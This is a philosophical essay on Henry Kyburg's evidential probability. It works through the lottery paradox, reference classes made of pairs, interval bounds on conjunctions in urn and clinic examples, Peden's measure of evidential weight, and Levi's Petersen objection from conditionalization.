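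In *Rational Belief*, Kyburg argued that the alternatives are worse. The agent has the same evidence about every ticket, so accepting that some will lose without accepting the same of the others would be "grotesquely arbitrary". She could refuse to accept any of the statements, but Kyburg thought that this would undermine ordinary statistical tests. Suppose a scientist draws 100 balls from an urn, returning each one, and gets 90 red. The scientist rejects the hypothesis that half the balls are red because such a sample would be extremely improbable if it were true. This dismisses the possibility that the hypothesis is true and the sample is a rare misleading one, much as accepting that a ticket will lose dismisses the possibility that it will win.

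Kyburg also had examples without lotteries, which answer the objection that lotteries are special because the agent knows in advance that one of the 1,000 statements is false. In one, someone building bookshelves compares each board in a long series with the next and finds no difference in length, yet the first board turns out to be definitely longer than the last. The comparisons can't all be correct, but there is no reason to reject any particular one. Kyburg wrote that rejecting them all would mean giving up on measurement. He also rejected the suggestion that neighboring boards are only *nearly* equal, because things nearly equal to the same thing may not be nearly equal to each other, so near equality can't support a theory of measurement.

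The boards are a better example than the tickets. Nobody needs to accept that a particular ticket will lose, because "it will almost certainly lose" is enough for every practical purpose. But builders and scientists rely on individual measurements without reservation, even though they expect some to be wrong.

Giving up the conjunction principle also limits long arguments. Even if ten premises are each acceptable and a conclusion follows from all ten, the agent may not be entitled to the conclusion. Kyburg regarded this as a natural feature of human inference, since confidence in the conclusion of a complex argument requires confidence in the premises taken together.

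A harder problem is how she should use what she has accepted. In Kyburg's theory, a statement in a body of knowledge has probability [1, 1] relative to it. If the practical corpus contains all 1,000 statements that a particular ticket will lose, each ticket is certain to lose relative to that corpus, but it is also certain that one will win. No ordinary probability function can match those values, so the theorem about finite sets of statements can't hold for such a corpus. Kyburg acknowledged in a note that the practical corpus may be inconsistent in the ordinary sense once we add everything that follows from it.

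This could cost her money. For each lottery ticket, she could sell someone a promise to pay a dollar if that ticket wins. If she is certain that the ticket will lose, any price seems good enough, even a twentieth of a cent. But if she sells all 1,000 promises at that price, she takes in only 50 cents and will certainly have to pay out a dollar.

Kyburg's account of the threshold can resolve this problem. A threshold of 0.99 suits people who never bet at odds beyond 99 to 1, but each of these promises is a bet at odds of almost 2,000 to 1. An agent who bets on single tickets needs a threshold above 0.999, and with that threshold she can't accept that any particular ticket will lose.

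## Pairs as the reference class

The range [0.3, 0.6] for "ball 17 is red and ball 17 is light" comes from using the urn as the reference class. But Kyburg's theory also allows sets of pairs as reference classes, and one such set gives the same statement a point probability of 0.42. If the agent may use that class, her point probabilities for the two conjuncts no longer lead to a range for the conjunction.

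### A statement about two balls

Suppose the agent wonders whether ball 3 is red and ball 8 is light. That is equivalent to asking whether the pair (3, 8) belongs to the set of pairs whose first ball is red and second ball is light. The obvious reference class is the *product class*, which contains every ordered pair of balls from the urn, including each ball paired with itself.

An urn of 100 balls has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. Any of the 70 red balls can come first and any of the 60 light balls can come second, so 4,200 pairs, or 42%, have a red ball followed by a light one. In general, if the two frequencies are p and q, the frequency in the product class is exactly pq. The number of balls that are both red and light doesn't affect this result, because every red ball forms a pair with every light ball.

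In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, Kyburg (1992) defined a frequency as the proportion of the things satisfying one formula that also satisfy another. His formal language needs nothing extra to handle pairs, because single balls satisfy a formula with one variable and pairs satisfy a formula with two.

Sometimes pairs are clearly the right choice. Thorn (2011), in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity*, described a cinema that showed a comedy and a documentary on the same day. Of the 100 people who went, 90 saw the comedy and 10 saw the documentary. We know that Pat went, but not which film Pat saw. Half the films were documentaries, yet the probability that Pat saw one is surely 0.1. That figure is a frequency among pairs of a person and the film that person saw. Thorn was replying to Joel Pust, who had argued that statistics about pairs and statistics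 about single things can't displace each other.

### The same ball twice

Kyburg introduced the product class in *In Defence of Intervals* with the example of an urn. Between 20% and 30% of the balls are red, so between 70% and 80% are not red, and between 40% and 60% are light. The frequency in the product class for "ball 14 is not red and ball 27 is light" is between 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

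He then asked about a single ball. "Ball 17 is not red and ball 17 is light" is equivalent to a statement about the pair (17, 17). This pair belongs to the product class, but also to a much smaller class, the *diagonal*, which contains only the pairs whose two members are the same ball. The diagonal is the original urn with each ball listed twice, so the frequency in it is the joint frequency, the proportion of balls that are both light and not red.

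Kyburg said that we know nothing about the frequency in the diagonal without further assumptions, and that we should therefore use the whole product class. That gives ball 17 the same interval, [0.28, 0.48], as the two different balls.

The agent does know something about the diagonal, because the conjunction bounds put its frequency between 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1 and 0.6. But [0.1, 0.6] contains [0.28, 0.48], so the two intervals don't conflict, and the strength rule selects the narrower one. Kyburg's answer still holds, though not quite for the reason he gave.

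In the urn with exact counts, the diagonal has the interval [0.3, 0.6] and the product class has the frequency 0.42. Strength selects 0.42.

### Why the product is always inside the bounds

This is not a coincidence of the numbers. For any two frequencies p and q,

pq − (p + q − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − q),

which can't be negative, so pq is never below p + q − 1. It is never below 0 either. And since p − pq = p(1 − q) and q − pq = q(1 − p), pq is never above p or q. It therefore always lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

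For the urn, pq is 0.12 above the lower bound and 0.18 below the upper bound. The 0.12 is 0.3 × 0.4, the proportion of pairs whose first ball isn't red and whose second isn't light.

If the agent knows only that the frequencies lie in the intervals [p₁, p₂] and [q₁, q₂], the same argument applies at each endpoint. The interval [p₁q₁, p₂q₂] always lies within the conjunction bounds.

The richness and specificity rules remove a statistic only if it conflicts with another. So when the agent knows only the two marginal frequencies, neither rule can remove the product class, even though the diagonal is a subset of it. The strength rule then selects the product class, and two point probabilities always give the conjunction a point probability. Whether the conjunction gets an interval or a point probability therefore depends on which classes the theory admits, and the agent can't settle this by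 counting the red balls or the light ones.

Loui's class of agreeing pairs, which gave 0.69 for the Republican Quaker, doesn't give a competing value here. The corresponding class would contain the pairs in which the first ball is red if and only if the second is light. The agent can't place (17, 17) in that class unless she already knows that ball 17 is red if and only if it is light.

### When the diagonal displaces the product

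The diagonal prevents the absurd results that multiplying could give when the two properties are logically related. "Ball 17 is red and ball 17 is not red" has a frequency of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the product class, but a frequency of exactly 0 in the diagonal, because no ball is both red and not red. These frequencies conflict and the diagonal is the more specific class, so the probability is 0.

"Ball 17 is red and ball 17 is red" has a frequency of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the product class. It is equivalent to "ball 17 is red", so 0.49 is a candidate for the simple statement too. Loui counted a product class as more specific than either of the classes that form it, so 0.49 would displace 0.7 if the urn and the product class were the only candidates. The diagonal prevents this because it is more specific than the product class and the frequency of red pairs in it is 0.7.

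Information about how often red and light occur together can also displace the product, but only if it is strong enough to rule out 0.42:

| What the agent learns | Interval on the diagonal | Probability for ball 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.42 |
| At least 40% of the balls are both | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.42 |
| Red balls are light at least as often as the others | [0.42, 0.6] | 0.42 |
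| Red balls are light more often than the others | [0.43, 0.6] | [0.43, 0.6] |
| At least 50% of the balls are both | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.6] |

The third row is hard to defend. The agent knows that the joint frequency is at least 0.42 and may be much higher, yet her probability stays at 0.42, the lowest possible value. Changing "at least as often" to "more often" raises the minimum joint frequency to 43 balls in 100 and turns her point probability into a range. An agent who used only the urn would start with [0.3, 0.6] and raise the lower end as she learned more.

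Kyburg expected real dependence to show up as extra knowledge. In his example, we might know that balls that aren't red are rarely light. We can put a number on this by supposing that at most a fifth of them are. At least 40% of all the balls are light and at most 30% are red, so at least 10% must be light and not red. At most 75% of the balls can be not red, because with any more, fewer than 40% would be light even if every red ball were. A fifth of 75% is 15%, so at most 15% of the balls are light and not red. The interval [0.1, 0.15] conflicts with [0.28, 0.48] and displaces it.

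### An upper limit that keeps falling

The diagonal preserves the probabilities of simple statements only when its interval conflicts with that of the product class. Suppose the agent knows that at most 80% of the balls are red and nothing else about their color. "Ball 17 is red" should have the probability [0, 0.8]. But the statement is also equivalent to "(17, 17) is a pair of red balls". At most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pairs in the product class consist of two red balls, so the interval for that class is [0, 0.64]. This lies inside [0, 0.8], so the intervals don't conflict, and the strength rule gives the statement the probability [0, 0.64].

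She could also use larger groups. Triples give [0, 0.512], and groups of ten give about [0, 0.11]. By repeating the conjunct often enough, she could bring the upper end as close to 0 as she liked without learning anything about the urn. With groups of ten, she would refuse to pay even 15 cents for a dollar ticket on a red ball, although 80% of the balls may be red.

The problem disappears if she knows that at least one ball in a thousand is red. The intervals are then [0.001, 0.8] for the diagonal and [0.000001, 0.64] for the pairs. They conflict, so the diagonal displaces the product class. It's hard to believe that a sound rule would depend on whether she knows this. If the theory uses the product class for statements about a single ball, it needs some way to exclude these repetitions.

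### Three properties and a new range

With three properties, admitting product classes doesn't always produce a point probability. Suppose the agent knows that 70% of the balls are red, 60% are light and 80% are smooth, and that 40% are both red and light and 50% are both light and smooth. The agent wants the probability that ball 17 is red, light and smooth.

The candidate classes are sets of triples. She can let all three positions vary freely, or she can require the same ball in two of them, or in all three:

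| Positions that must hold the same ball | Frequency of "red, light, smooth" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Red and light | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Light and smooth | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Red and smooth | [0.5, 0.7] × 0.6 = [0.30, 0.42] |
| All three | [0.3, 0.4] |

The last row follows from the 60% of balls that are light. Of every 60 light balls, 40 are red and 50 are smooth, so at least 30 and at most 40 are both red and smooth.

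Specificity removes 0.336, because 0.32 and 0.35 come from narrower classes and conflict with it. But those two figures also conflict with each other, and neither class contains the other. The later rules, which use the shortest cover, give [0.32, 0.35]. Kyburg's rules of the 1980s set both figures aside and give [0.3, 0.4]. Both sets of rules again give an interval, even though the agent has exact figures for all three properties and for two of the three combinations.

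The number of classes to consider grows quickly. Three conjuncts can be grouped in five ways, four in 15 ways and ten in 115,975 ways. Kyburg admitted that compound statements lead to "exponential difficulties" in general, but added that Bayesians face them too.

### Two different balls from one urn

If the agent knows that balls 3 and 8 are different balls, she knows that the pair (3, 8) is not on the diagonal. So she can place it in the smaller class of pairs of distinct balls, where the frequency isn't exactly pq.

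Let N be the number of balls in the urn, |A| the number that are red, |B| the number that are light and |A∩B| the number that are both. The product class has N² pairs, of which N are on the diagonal, so N(N − 1) pairs remain. Of the |A||B| pairs with a red ball followed by a light one, |A∩B| are on the diagonal, because each ball that is both red and light forms such a pair with itself. The frequency among pairs of distinct balls is therefore

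(|A||B| − |A∩B|) / (N(N − 1)).

The unknown overlap is back. Suppose an urn has ten balls, of which seven are red and six are light. Between three and six balls are then both, and each possibility gives a different frequency:

| Balls that are both | Frequency for one ball | Frequency for two distinct balls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 39/90 ≈ 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 38/90 ≈ 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 37/90 ≈ 0.411 |
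| 6 | 0.6 | 36/90 = 0.400 |

So even for two different balls, exact counts leave a range of possible frequencies, from 0.400 to 0.433. A larger overlap lowers the frequency because a red ball in first place is then more likely to be light, which leaves fewer light balls for second place. The range is narrower than for a single ball by a factor of N − 1. In an urn of 100 balls with the same proportions, it is only about 0.418 to 0.421.

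Kyburg considered distinct balls too, but his printed formula is wrong. For his urn, he gave the range as 0.28N²/(N(N − 1)) to 0.48N²/(N(N − 1)). He subtracted the diagonal pairs from the total but not from the pairs he was counting. For ten balls, his formula gives about 0.311 to 0.533, while the correct range is about 0.267 to 0.489. The formula can even give a frequency above 1. If an urn has two balls and both have both properties, it gives 4/2 = 2 instead of 1. The error is at most 1/(N − 1), so it is small for a large urn.

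The range for distinct balls always contains pq, so it never conflicts with the product class. An agent who applies the strength rule strictly should therefore ignore that the balls are different and go back to 0.42. But in the urn of ten, no possible overlap gives a frequency of 0.42, either for one ball or for two distinct balls, so she would be using a figure that she can prove is not the frequency in the more specific class.

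### Does multiplying assume independence?

Kyburg called using the product class for ball 17 a straightforward statistical computation and denied that it involved any independence assumption. But Loui, who had worked with Kyburg on the program, wrote that the product class "embeds a kind of independence assumption".

For statements about two balls, Kyburg is right. The frequency of 0.42 among all pairs follows from arithmetic, and it would be the same if every light ball were red. The product class contains every combination of two balls, so the color of the first ball in a pair is always independent of the weight of the second.

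The argument from certain loss gives the same result. Suppose each of the 10,000 pairs has a ticket that pays a dollar if the first ball is red and the second is light. Exactly 4,200 tickets will pay. Anyone who buys them all at 43 cents spends $4,300 and gets back $4,200. Anyone who sells them all at 41 cents collects $4,100 and pays out $4,200.

The argument fails for a single ball. An agent who buys the 100 tickets on the diagonal at 43 cents each might gain or lose, yet under a point probability of 0.42 she should pay no more than 42 cents for each. Kyburg's usual defense of his limits therefore supports 0.42 for two balls and [0.3, 0.6] for one.

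Kyburg's account of the strength rule in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* helps to explain the disagreement. In his example, a Mormon man applies for insurance. The insurer may keep using the death rate of a broader class unless it knows that the rate among Mormons is different. The insurer then considers only models in which the rate among Mormons falls within the interval for the broader class. Kyburg stressed that the insurer doesn't add the claim that the rate falls there to its body of knowledge.

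For ball 17, the broader class is the product class, with a frequency of 0.42, and the narrower one is the diagonal. The agent considers only the models in which the diagonal also has a frequency of 0.42. In the urn of 100, those are the models in which 42 balls are both red and light, exactly those in which color and weight are independent. As Kyburg said, she doesn't accept that color and weight are independent, but her probability comes only from the possible urns in which they are, so Loui's description seems fair.

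Kyburg added that restricting the models in this way is clearly always possible. But it isn't possible if the agent knows that the urn holds ten balls, because it would require 4.2 of them to be both red and light.

There is also little reason to treat the diagonal like the rest of its class. The agent knows that the diagonal differs from the other pairs because only there must both properties belong to the same ball, whereas an insurer may have no idea whether being a Mormon affects a man's death rate. If heavy balls tend to be red because of the paint, for example, the connection affects the frequency on the diagonal but not in the whole product class.

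Pollock arrived at the same number more explicitly, by arguing that it is reasonable to assume independence until we learn otherwise. One can dispute that default.

### Which pairs the theory admits

Kyburg's statements of the theory differ on whether the agent may use pairs as the reference class for a statement about one ball. The simple system in *Objective Probability* allows pairs and larger groups to be individuals, but it requires each sentence to be equivalent to a statement about exactly one individual. "Ball 17 is red and ball 17 is light" attributes a combined property to ball 17, so it can't also be a statement about the pair (17, 17). This rules out the product class, so the probability is [0.3, 0.6].

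Kyburg saw that requirement as a limitation, and his general 1983 definition allows equivalences between statements about different individuals. These equivalences let a coin toss determine whether Sally goes to the movies, but they also let the pair (17, 17) stand in for ball 17.

In *Rational Belief*, a report from the same year that relies on the 1974 system, he wrote that the theory must restrict which terms can serve as the reference class and the target property. He called these matters "somewhat difficult" and didn't list the restrictions. Loui found that the product class is always a candidate under both the 1974 and the 1983 rules. He discussed one property and two classes, but the same construction works for two properties and one class. By 1988, Kyburg treated the product class as the standard model for "P and Q" in general.

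However, the most restricted language Loui proposed for practical programs allows intersections of classes and combinations of the agreeing-pairs kind, but not plain product classes. For a conjunction about ball 17, that leaves only the urn and its range.

In the 2001 version, as Haenni and colleagues restate it, whoever sets up the language decides whether pairs can form a reference class. A frequency statement is well formed only if its reference class comes from one specified list of predicates and its target property from another. These rules are meant to block spurious inferences. The product class is a candidate if and only if the lists provide for pairs of balls from the urn. Thorn cites the same book for a preference for logically stronger reference classes, whether they contain single things, pairs or triples. But that preference applies only to classes already on the list, and it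 can't remove the product class when nothing conflicts with it.

Banning all pairs as reference classes would go too far, because it would exclude the example of Pat's film and every statement about two balls. A narrower restriction would allow the product class unless the agent knows that both parts of the statement concern the same thing. This restriction has to depend on what she knows rather than on how many names the sentence contains. Suppose Ann and Bob have each picked a ball from the urn of 100, and the agent doesn't know whether they picked the same one. The product class then gives a probability of 0.42 that Ann's ball is red and Bob's is light. If she learns that they picked different balls, the probability becomes about [0.418, 0.421], provided that she uses the class of distinct pairs. If she learns that they picked the same ball, it becomes [0.3, 0.6].

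## How a change of reference class moves the bounds on a conjunction

The agent at the urn had only one class of balls to use, but a patient belongs to many classes, and a doctor may have different figures for each. Suppose a doctor wants the probability that a particular patient has both conditions A and B. Her answer depends on which classes her figures describe, even when the probabilities of A and B stay the same. At first, she uses only classes of single patients, not classes of pairs.

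### A clinic and its older patients

The patient belongs to class R, the patients of a large clinic. In R, 70% have A and 60% have B, but nobody has recorded how many have both. These are the same figures as in the urn example, so the probability that this patient has both is [0.3, 0.6].

Then the doctor learns that the patient is over 70. Among the clinic's patients over 70, class S, 90% have A and 80% have B, so the proportion with both is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 and at most 0.8. The interval [0.7, 0.8] lies entirely above [0.3, 0.6], the interval for the whole clinic, so the two conflict. Because S is part of R, specificity removes the interval for the whole clinic, and the probability that the patient has both is now [0.7, 0.8].

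Suppose instead that she knows only that at least half of the older patients (S) have A and at least half have B. The proportion with both is then at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and could be as high as 1, which gives the interval [0, 1]. This contains [0.3, 0.6], so the two intervals don't conflict and she still uses the clinic's interval.

Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defended this kind of answer with the example of a pile of 40 cards, half of them red. Someone learns that a card belongs to a certain subset of the pile, but knows nothing about how many cards in the subset are red. Peden argued that she has no reason to think the subset unrepresentative, so her probability that the card is red should stay at one half. Every card belongs to a class that contains only itself. If narrower classes took precedence even when we knew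 nothing about them, her probability would be [0, 1] until she saw the card.

The older patients' figures would take over if the doctor found that at least 65% of them have A and at least 75% have B. The bounds on having both would then be [0.4, 1], which conflicts with [0.3, 0.6] and so replaces it. As with the Mets, learning more would widen the interval, here to twice its width.

The older patients' interval for A alone is [0.65, 1], which contains the clinic's 0.7, so the probability of A is still 0.7. But the upper bound for "A and B" is 1, which is too high because nobody can have both conditions without having A. The doctor could pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if "A and B" is true, and sell a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true for 70 cents. Each trade is within her limits, but together they lose her at least 20 cents.

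This violates Kyburg's principle that a statement's lower probability is never higher than that of any statement it entails. "Not A" entails "not both A and B", but here "not A" has a lower probability of 0.3 and "not both" has one of 0. This happens because the rules are applied to each statement separately, so the probability of A comes from the whole clinic and that of "A and B" from its older patients. Capping the conjunction's upper probability at 0.7 would fix this example, but the rules of richness, specificity and strength include no such step.

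### A different class for each condition

Now suppose the doctor's figures come from two classes. R1 contains the patients of a clinic that tests only for A, and 70% of them have A. R2 contains the members of an insurance plan that records only B, and 60% of them have B. The patient belongs to both classes. The probability of A is still 0.7, and the probability of B is still 0.6.

In R1, the frequency of B could be anything from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the frequency of having both conditions is therefore max(0, 0.7 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the upper bound is min(0.7, 1) = 0.7. The same calculation for R2 gives [0, 0.6]. For people who belong to both classes, the interval is [0, 1] because, as Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg point out, a property can be common in each of two classes and very rare among members of both. These three intervals are nested, so the doctor uses the narrowest, [0, 0.6], which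 has a lower bound of 0 instead of the earlier 0.3.

That bound came from counting exceptions within one class, but here the people known to lack A are in the clinic and those known to lack B are in the insurance plan. If each class has 1,000 members and 200 people belong to both, all 200 could be among the clinic's 300 patients without A, in which case none of them has both conditions.

The two conditions might even exclude each other. Suppose A is high blood pressure and B is low blood pressure. They couldn't have frequencies of 0.7 and 0.6 in a single class, because these add up to more than 1, but they can in two different classes. If the doctor knows that A and B exclude each other, the probability of both is 0, and the probability of each changes too. Because 60% of the plan's members have low blood pressure, at most 40% can have high blood pressure. The interval [0, 0.4] conflicts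 with the clinic's 0.7, and neither class is part of the other, so the probability of A becomes the cover of these two values, [0, 0.7]. The same reasoning gives B the probability [0, 0.6].

The doctor can sometimes recover a lower bound if she knows how many people the classes share, as Loui observed for a single property. Suppose 800 people belong to both. At most 300 of them lack A and at most 400 lack B, so at least 100 have both conditions. At most 600 have B, so at most 600 have both. The frequency among the 800 is then between 0.125 and 0.75. Other overlaps give these results:

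| People in both classes of 1,000 | Frequency of "A and B" among them | Probability for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.6] |
| 700 | [0, 0.86] | [0, 0.6] |
| 800 | [0.125, 0.75] | [0.125, 0.75] |
| 900 | [0.22, 0.67] | [0.22, 0.67] |
| 1,000 | [0.3, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.6] |

The lower bound rises above 0 only when the classes share more than 700 people, and it reaches 0.3 only when the classes are identical. With 800 or 900 shared members, the upper bound is again too high. The probability of B alone is still 0.6 in both rows, because the possible frequencies of B in the overlap include 0.6.

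In Kyburg's theory, the range for a conjunction can't be calculated from the probabilities of its two parts alone. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the doctor gets [0.3, 0.6] if both come from the same reference class, but [0, 0.6] if they come from different ones.

Many other theories would keep the lower bound of 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* derives the bounds from the two probabilities, without mentioning reference classes, and connects them to Bruno de Finetti's theorem about coherent probabilities. Any ordinary probability function that gives A 0.7 and B 0.6 must give their conjunction at least 0.3. Kyburg's [0, 0.6] is compatible with such functions because it includes the values from 0.3 to 0.6, but none of them can assign the conjunction a value below 0.3.

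Those extra values can cost the doctor money. Suppose she buys a dollar ticket on A for 70 cents and one on B for 60 cents, and sells a dollar ticket on "A and B" for 10 cents. She has spent $1.20 overall. She collects a dollar if the patient has only one condition, and if he has both, she collects two dollars and pays one out. She can't get back more than a dollar, so she loses at least 20 cents.

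Still, she doesn't know of any group in which at least 30% of people have both conditions. If she sold 10-cent tickets on "A and B" for everyone who belongs to both classes, she might keep all the money. But if fewer than 30% of that group had both conditions, A would have to be rarer there than in the clinic, or B rarer there than in the plan. By setting her probabilities at 0.7 and 0.6, she already treats this patient as typical of the clinic for A and of the plan for B. So 0.3 is hard to reject as a guide to her bets on this patient, even though it isn't a known limit on any frequency.

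### The same patient in a class of pairs

The doctor could also use the product class of R1 and R2, which pairs every clinic patient with every member of the insurance plan. In 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of these pairs, the first person has A and the second has B. The patient paired with himself belongs to this class because he is in both the clinic and the plan. The frequency 0.42 lies inside [0, 0.6], so the strength rule selects it, and the conjunction has a point probability again.

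Pairs also change her answers in the earlier situations:

| What the doctor knows | Single patients only | Pairs admitted |
|---|---|---|
| R: A 0.7, B 0.6 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.42 |
| S: A 0.9, B 0.8 | [0.7, 0.8] | 0.72 |
| S: at least 0.5 for each | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.42 |
| S: A at least 0.65, B at least 0.75 | [0.4, 1] | [0.525, 0.7] |
| R1: A 0.7; R2: B 0.6 | [0, 0.6] | 0.42 |

In the fourth row, the absurd upper limit of 1 disappears when the reference class consists of pairs, each made up of any patient of the clinic and any of its older patients. The lower limit for this class is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and the upper limit is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

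Admitting pairs also removes the difference between having one class and having two, since both now give 0.42. The doctor can calculate the probability of the conjunction from 0.7 and 0.6, as long as she has no stronger information about people who belong to both classes. But her answer no longer shows whether anyone has looked for A and B in the same group.

### Where the width comes from

Doctors rarely have complete counts, so approximate statistics usually widen the interval. Larger samples reduce this added width, as with the balls in the warehouse. The width due to the unknown overlap between A and B remains until the clinic records both conditions in the same patients.

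When the doctor's figures for A and B come from different classes, the overlap between the classes is unknown as well. The patient's group may be unusual for the clinic, the plan or both. Testing the clinic's patients for B would restore a lower bound within the clinic, even if nobody recorded which patients had both conditions.

Conflict between classes can make an interval wide even when every figure is an exact joint frequency. Suppose the clinic and the plan have each tested all their members for both conditions. In the clinic, 20% have both, and in the plan, 55% do. Neither class is part of the other, so the shortest cover gives the patient the probability [0.2, 0.55]. The doctor lacks figures for people who belong to both classes. If the clinic and the plan repeated their tests, they would get the same conflicting figures.

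### Does a wide interval mean little evidence?

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a hypothesis from the *weight* of the argument for it, meaning the amount of relevant evidence. A forecast of calm weather lowers the probability of wind tomorrow but adds to the weight. Keynes doubted that anyone could measure weight. Kyburg proposed in 1961 to measure it by the width of his intervals, and in 1968 he limited the proposal to evidence "of the same sort".

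Peden extends the proposal beyond that limit and defines the weight as

1 − (upper end − lower end).

A point probability has a weight of 1, and [0, 1] has a weight of 0.

The measure handles a puzzle of Karl Popper's well. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5. After she sees 3,000 tosses, half of them heads, her probability is still 0.5. Popper objected that a single number can't show what she has learned. In Kyburg's system, the interval for heads narrows from [0, 1] to about [0.47, 0.53], so its weight rises from 0 to 0.94.

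Keynes assumed that relevant evidence always adds weight, but Peden rejects this. In Teddy Seidenfeld's example, someone wants to know whether a hollow cube's volume falls within a certain range. Filling the cube with liquid gives a probability of [0.01, 0.03] that it does, while measuring an edge gives [0.97, 0.99]. Without data on how the two methods behave together, the combined probability is [0.01, 0.99]. The weight falls from 0.98 after one measurement to 0.02 after both. Peden argues that the person then has more relevant statements, but that together they are less informative about the volume.

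The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents conflicting evidence as a case that such a measure gets wrong. In its example, one witness says that a coin is biased toward heads, and an equally reliable witness says that it is biased toward tails. We can accept Peden's answer if weight means how informative the evidence is as a whole, but then weight no longer measures the amount of evidence in the ordinary sense.

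Peden's examples all concern single hypotheses, and a conjunction with an unknown overlap is a harder test. When both rates come from the clinic, the doctor's weight is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.7 for "A and B". When the rates come from two different classes, the weight for "A and B" falls to 0.4. This looks right at first, because she lacks relevant evidence about the conjunction in both cases, and more of it is missing when the rates come from two classes.

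Unfortunately, the weight also depends on the rates themselves. Suppose the clinic has tested every patient for A and for B but has lost the records of who had both. If both rates are 0.5, the interval is [0, 0.5] and the weight is 0.5. If both are 0.99, the interval is [0.98, 0.99] and the weight is 0.99, even though the number of patients, the tests and the missing records are the same. The difference is larger when the rates come from separate classes. Two rates of 0.99 then give [0, 0.99] and a weight of 0.01, while two rates of 0.01 give [0, 0.01] and a weight of 0.99.

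The measure tracks how precisely the evidence fixes a probability, which need not match the amount of evidence behind it. Peden could reply that two rates of 0.01 do give the doctor more information, since they almost settle that the patient doesn't have both conditions. But a probability of exactly 0.5 has a weight of 1 and settles nothing about the patient.

Classes of pairs make the mismatch worse. When the doctor's rates come from two classes, admitting pairs raises the weight for "A and B" from 0.4 to 1, even though nobody has examined another patient. Kyburg's restriction to evidence of the same sort is safer. A narrower interval is a reasonable sign of more evidence if the clinic keeps the same kind of records and only the samples grow, but it may not be if the interval comes from a different class or a different rule about classes.

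## The objection from conditional probability: Levi, Seidenfeld and Kyburg's reply

In standard probability theory, the probability of a conjunction depends on a conditional probability:

P(S and T) = P(T) × P(S given T).

If 60% of the balls in an urn are light and three-quarters of the light balls are red, then 45% of the balls are both light and red. Most theories of rational belief add to this multiplication rule a rule for learning, *conditionalization*, which says that someone who learns T and nothing else should adopt her old P(S given T) as her new probability for S. Together, the two rules imply that an agent's probability for "S and T" must equal her probability for T times the probability she would give S if she learned T.

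Kyburg's probabilities can violate this relation because learning T may put the individual in a new reference class, and the probabilities of S, T and their conjunction may each be based on a different class. Isaac Levi pressed this objection against Kyburg for decades.

### Learning that ball 17 is light

The agent with the urn of 100 balls knows that 70 are red and 60 are light. If she uses only classes of single balls, "ball 17 is red and ball 17 is light" has probability [0.3, 0.6]. Now she learns that ball 17 is light. Between 30 and 60 of the 60 light balls are red, so the frequency of red among them is [0.5, 1]. That interval contains 0.7, the frequency of red in the whole urn, so the two don't conflict, and by the strength rule the probability of "ball 17 is red" stays at 0.7.

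Conditionalization would have given her [0.5, 1], which we get by dividing 0.3 and 0.6 by 0.6. Kyburg's rules instead give her 0.7, the value she would have reached by conditionalizing if she had first multiplied the two frequencies to get 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the conjunction. But she declined to multiply them before she learned anything. The same thing happens if she learns that ball 17 isn't light. The frequency of red among the other 40 balls is [0.25, 1], and the probability stays at 0.7.

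If she had used the product class, the conjunction would have had a probability of 0.42 from the start. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 0.7, so the tie would hold. It breaks here because she applies the strength rule to single balls after learning but doesn't allow it for choosing a class of pairs beforehand. Since 0.42 lies inside [0.3, 0.6], she hasn't contradicted herself. But her probability for red given light has gone from a range to a point, although nobody has looked at the color of any light ball.

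### Petersen the Swede

Levi's best-known example has the same structure. In it, 90% of Swedes are Protestants. Petersen is a Swede, so the probability that he is a Protestant is 0.9. But Petersen also lives in Malmö, and the agent knows only that the proportion of Protestants among Swedes there is either 85% or 95%.

The interval for Malmö, [0.85, 0.95], contains 0.9, so on Kyburg's rules the answer remains 0.9. We can see the clash with conditionalization in four steps:

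1. If the agent learned that the figure for Malmö is 95%, she would have an exact statistic for the narrower class. It would conflict with 0.9 and displace it, so her probability would be 0.95.
2. If she learned that the figure is 85%, her probability would be 0.85.
3. Let x be her present probability that the figure is 95%. By the multiplication rule, "Petersen is a Protestant and the figure is 95%" has the probability 0.95x, and "Petersen is a Protestant and the figure is 85%" has the probability 0.85(1 − x).
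4. One of the two conjunctions is true if Petersen is a Protestant, so the probability that he is one is their sum, 0.85 + 0.1x. This equals 0.9 only if x is 0.5.

The agent has no statistics that bear on x, so Kyburg's own theory assigns x the interval [0, 1]. Conditionalization then gives the interval [0.85, 0.95] for Petersen. By answering 0.9, the agent acts as if she thought the two figures for Malmö equally likely, though she would say she has no idea.

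The implied opinion about Malmö also changes with the two possible figures in a way that nobody's actual opinion would. If the figures were 89% and 99%, the answer would still be 0.9, but x would now have to be 0.1. If they were 91% and 99%, the interval for Malmö would conflict with 0.9, and the answer would be [0.91, 0.99].

Levi instead bases direct inference on the narrowest class to which the agent knows the case belongs, however vague the statistics for that class. If the agent applies this rule to everything she knows about Petersen, she may get a useless answer. He lives on a particular street and has a particular occupation, and she has no figures for the proportion of Protestants among people like him in all these respects.

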